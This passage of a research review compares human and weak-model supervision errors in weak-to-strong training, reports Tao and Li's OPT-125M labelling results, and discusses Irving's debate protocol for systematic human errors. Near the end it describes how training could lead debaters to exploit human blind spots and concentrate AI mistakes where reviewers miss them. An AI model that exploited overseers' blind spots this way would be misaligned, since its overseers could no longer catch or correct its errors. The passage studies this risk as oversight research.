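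The human comparison may also have favoured ILR. DPO penalises moving away from the starting model, and Ye and colleagues tested several strengths of this penalty. They collected new comparisons for only one strength and reused them for the others, so the other versions of DPO learned from comparisons of another model's answers.

They also say that the human study confirms that students can surpass their supervisors. The evidence is weaker than with small models, where the student was more accurate than its supervisor in all four settings. Workers preferred the new answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence in only about 20% of comparisons, and they were generally more confident when they chose the human answer. That is enough for ILR to find some improvements, but it doesn't show that the student was better overall.

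Human errors can differ from a small model's. In one of the replaced answers, a worker asked to explain "random forest", a machine learning method, described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. A small language model may well know the term yet fail at arithmetic that most people can do. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that limiting people's time also produces different mistakes from giving them a task beyond their ability.

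The small models' errors were at least harder to handle than random ones. In one maths setting, three versions of DPO designed for noisy preferences reached 33.9% to 35.3% accuracy after four rounds, compared with 34.1% for ordinary DPO and 37.9% for ILR. Ye and colleagues suggest that the three versions did poorly because some assume random label flips, while the small models' mistakes were systematic.

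Later papers still use model labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the weak model as simulating human supervision, and *Trust Functions* (2026) uses internal activations to predict which of a weak model's labels to trust. A filter that learns to detect a weak model's mistakes may not detect human ones. No 2026 study appears to have replaced the weak model's labels in such experiments with labels containing real human errors.

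### A weak teacher trained on human labels

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared a weak model's preference labels with people's. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. They trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, on half the human-labelled pairs, and it then labelled the remaining pairs. They trained one student model on OPT-125M's labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs.

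A separate reward model scored the students' responses. The table shows results for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 2.2 before training. The last two rows use only pairs whose label contradicted the human label.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
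| Only OPT-125M's disagreements | 0% | 4.01 |
| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | 1.53 |

OPT-125M disagreed with people on almost two in five pairs, yet its labels were about as useful as theirs. Over five random splits of the data, students trained on OPT-125M's labels scored 4.81 on average, and those trained on human labels scored 4.67. This small lead is uncertain because the results for each source typically varied between splits by more than that difference. The student trained on labels from GPT-4, which was not itself trained on the human labels, did slightly worse than either, with a score of 4.52.

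Random reversals did much more harm than OPT-125M's labels, even though both contradicted people equally often. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people about pairs of similar quality, where choosing the "wrong" response does little harm. Random reversals also affect pairs in which one response is clearly better. AlpacaFarm's random flips do too, so they may exaggerate the harm from ordinary disagreements about responses of similar quality.

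OPT-125M may have been right in many of the cases where it disagreed with the human labels. The reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher than the human one in 44.3% of them. In one case, people had preferred a reply that answered a question about healthy vegetables with another question, while OPT-125M chose the reply that named some vegetables. But the reward model can also be wrong, and if it shared a human bias, its scores would not reveal that bias.

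OPT-125M is also a poor example of an independent annotator that errs like people, because it learned from tens of thousands of human labels. That training would teach it the workers' shared habits but average out many of their random individual slips, so it would be a poor choice for simulating those slips. The study is good evidence that such a model can replace human labels for training a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the model's mistakes match people's.

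Tao and Li also dispute the poor results that Burns and colleagues got on preferences. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student predicted human choices, while Tao and Li scored the responses that a trained chatbot wrote. If human labels are noisy, a student can match them less often without producing worse responses. The two studies also used different models and data, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the difference in results.

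### Errors that asking again cannot fix

When people supervise a system more capable than themselves, their systematic errors are a greater threat than their random ones. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains this for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer smaller questions that help settle it.

If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. If a misconception lowers their accuracy to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. The only solution is to infer the answer from other questions that people answer correctly.

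Irving assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which questions to avoid. In the proposed protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite people's answers to any share of questions up to ε. If both debaters are arbitrarily capable, Alice can win only with an argument that holds even when the errors are in the worst possible places.

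The error rate ε depends on which questions it is measured over, so a low ε on ordinary questions doesn't make the debate safe. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but if training leads the debaters to take half their questions from that 1%, people will be wrong about half of what the debaters ask.

A commenter on the post also pointed out that even a tiny share of all possible questions could include every question that matters for a particular claim. Bob could then overwrite all the relevant answers, and Alice would lose even when the claim was true. So a bound loose enough to cover human error might prevent people from learning anything useful.

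Someone in the same discussion asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to use larger teams with more expertise and time, where this produces more accurate answers. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second option is practical, but it sets ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate, and people's real error rate could be higher.

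A weak model can't supply the missing measurement, because it may miss different mistakes than people do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation will concentrate AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If a weak model reviewed the work during training, the remaining mistakes would tend to be ones it misses. People might catch some of them easily, but the test would not show how the system behaves when training favours mistakes that people miss.
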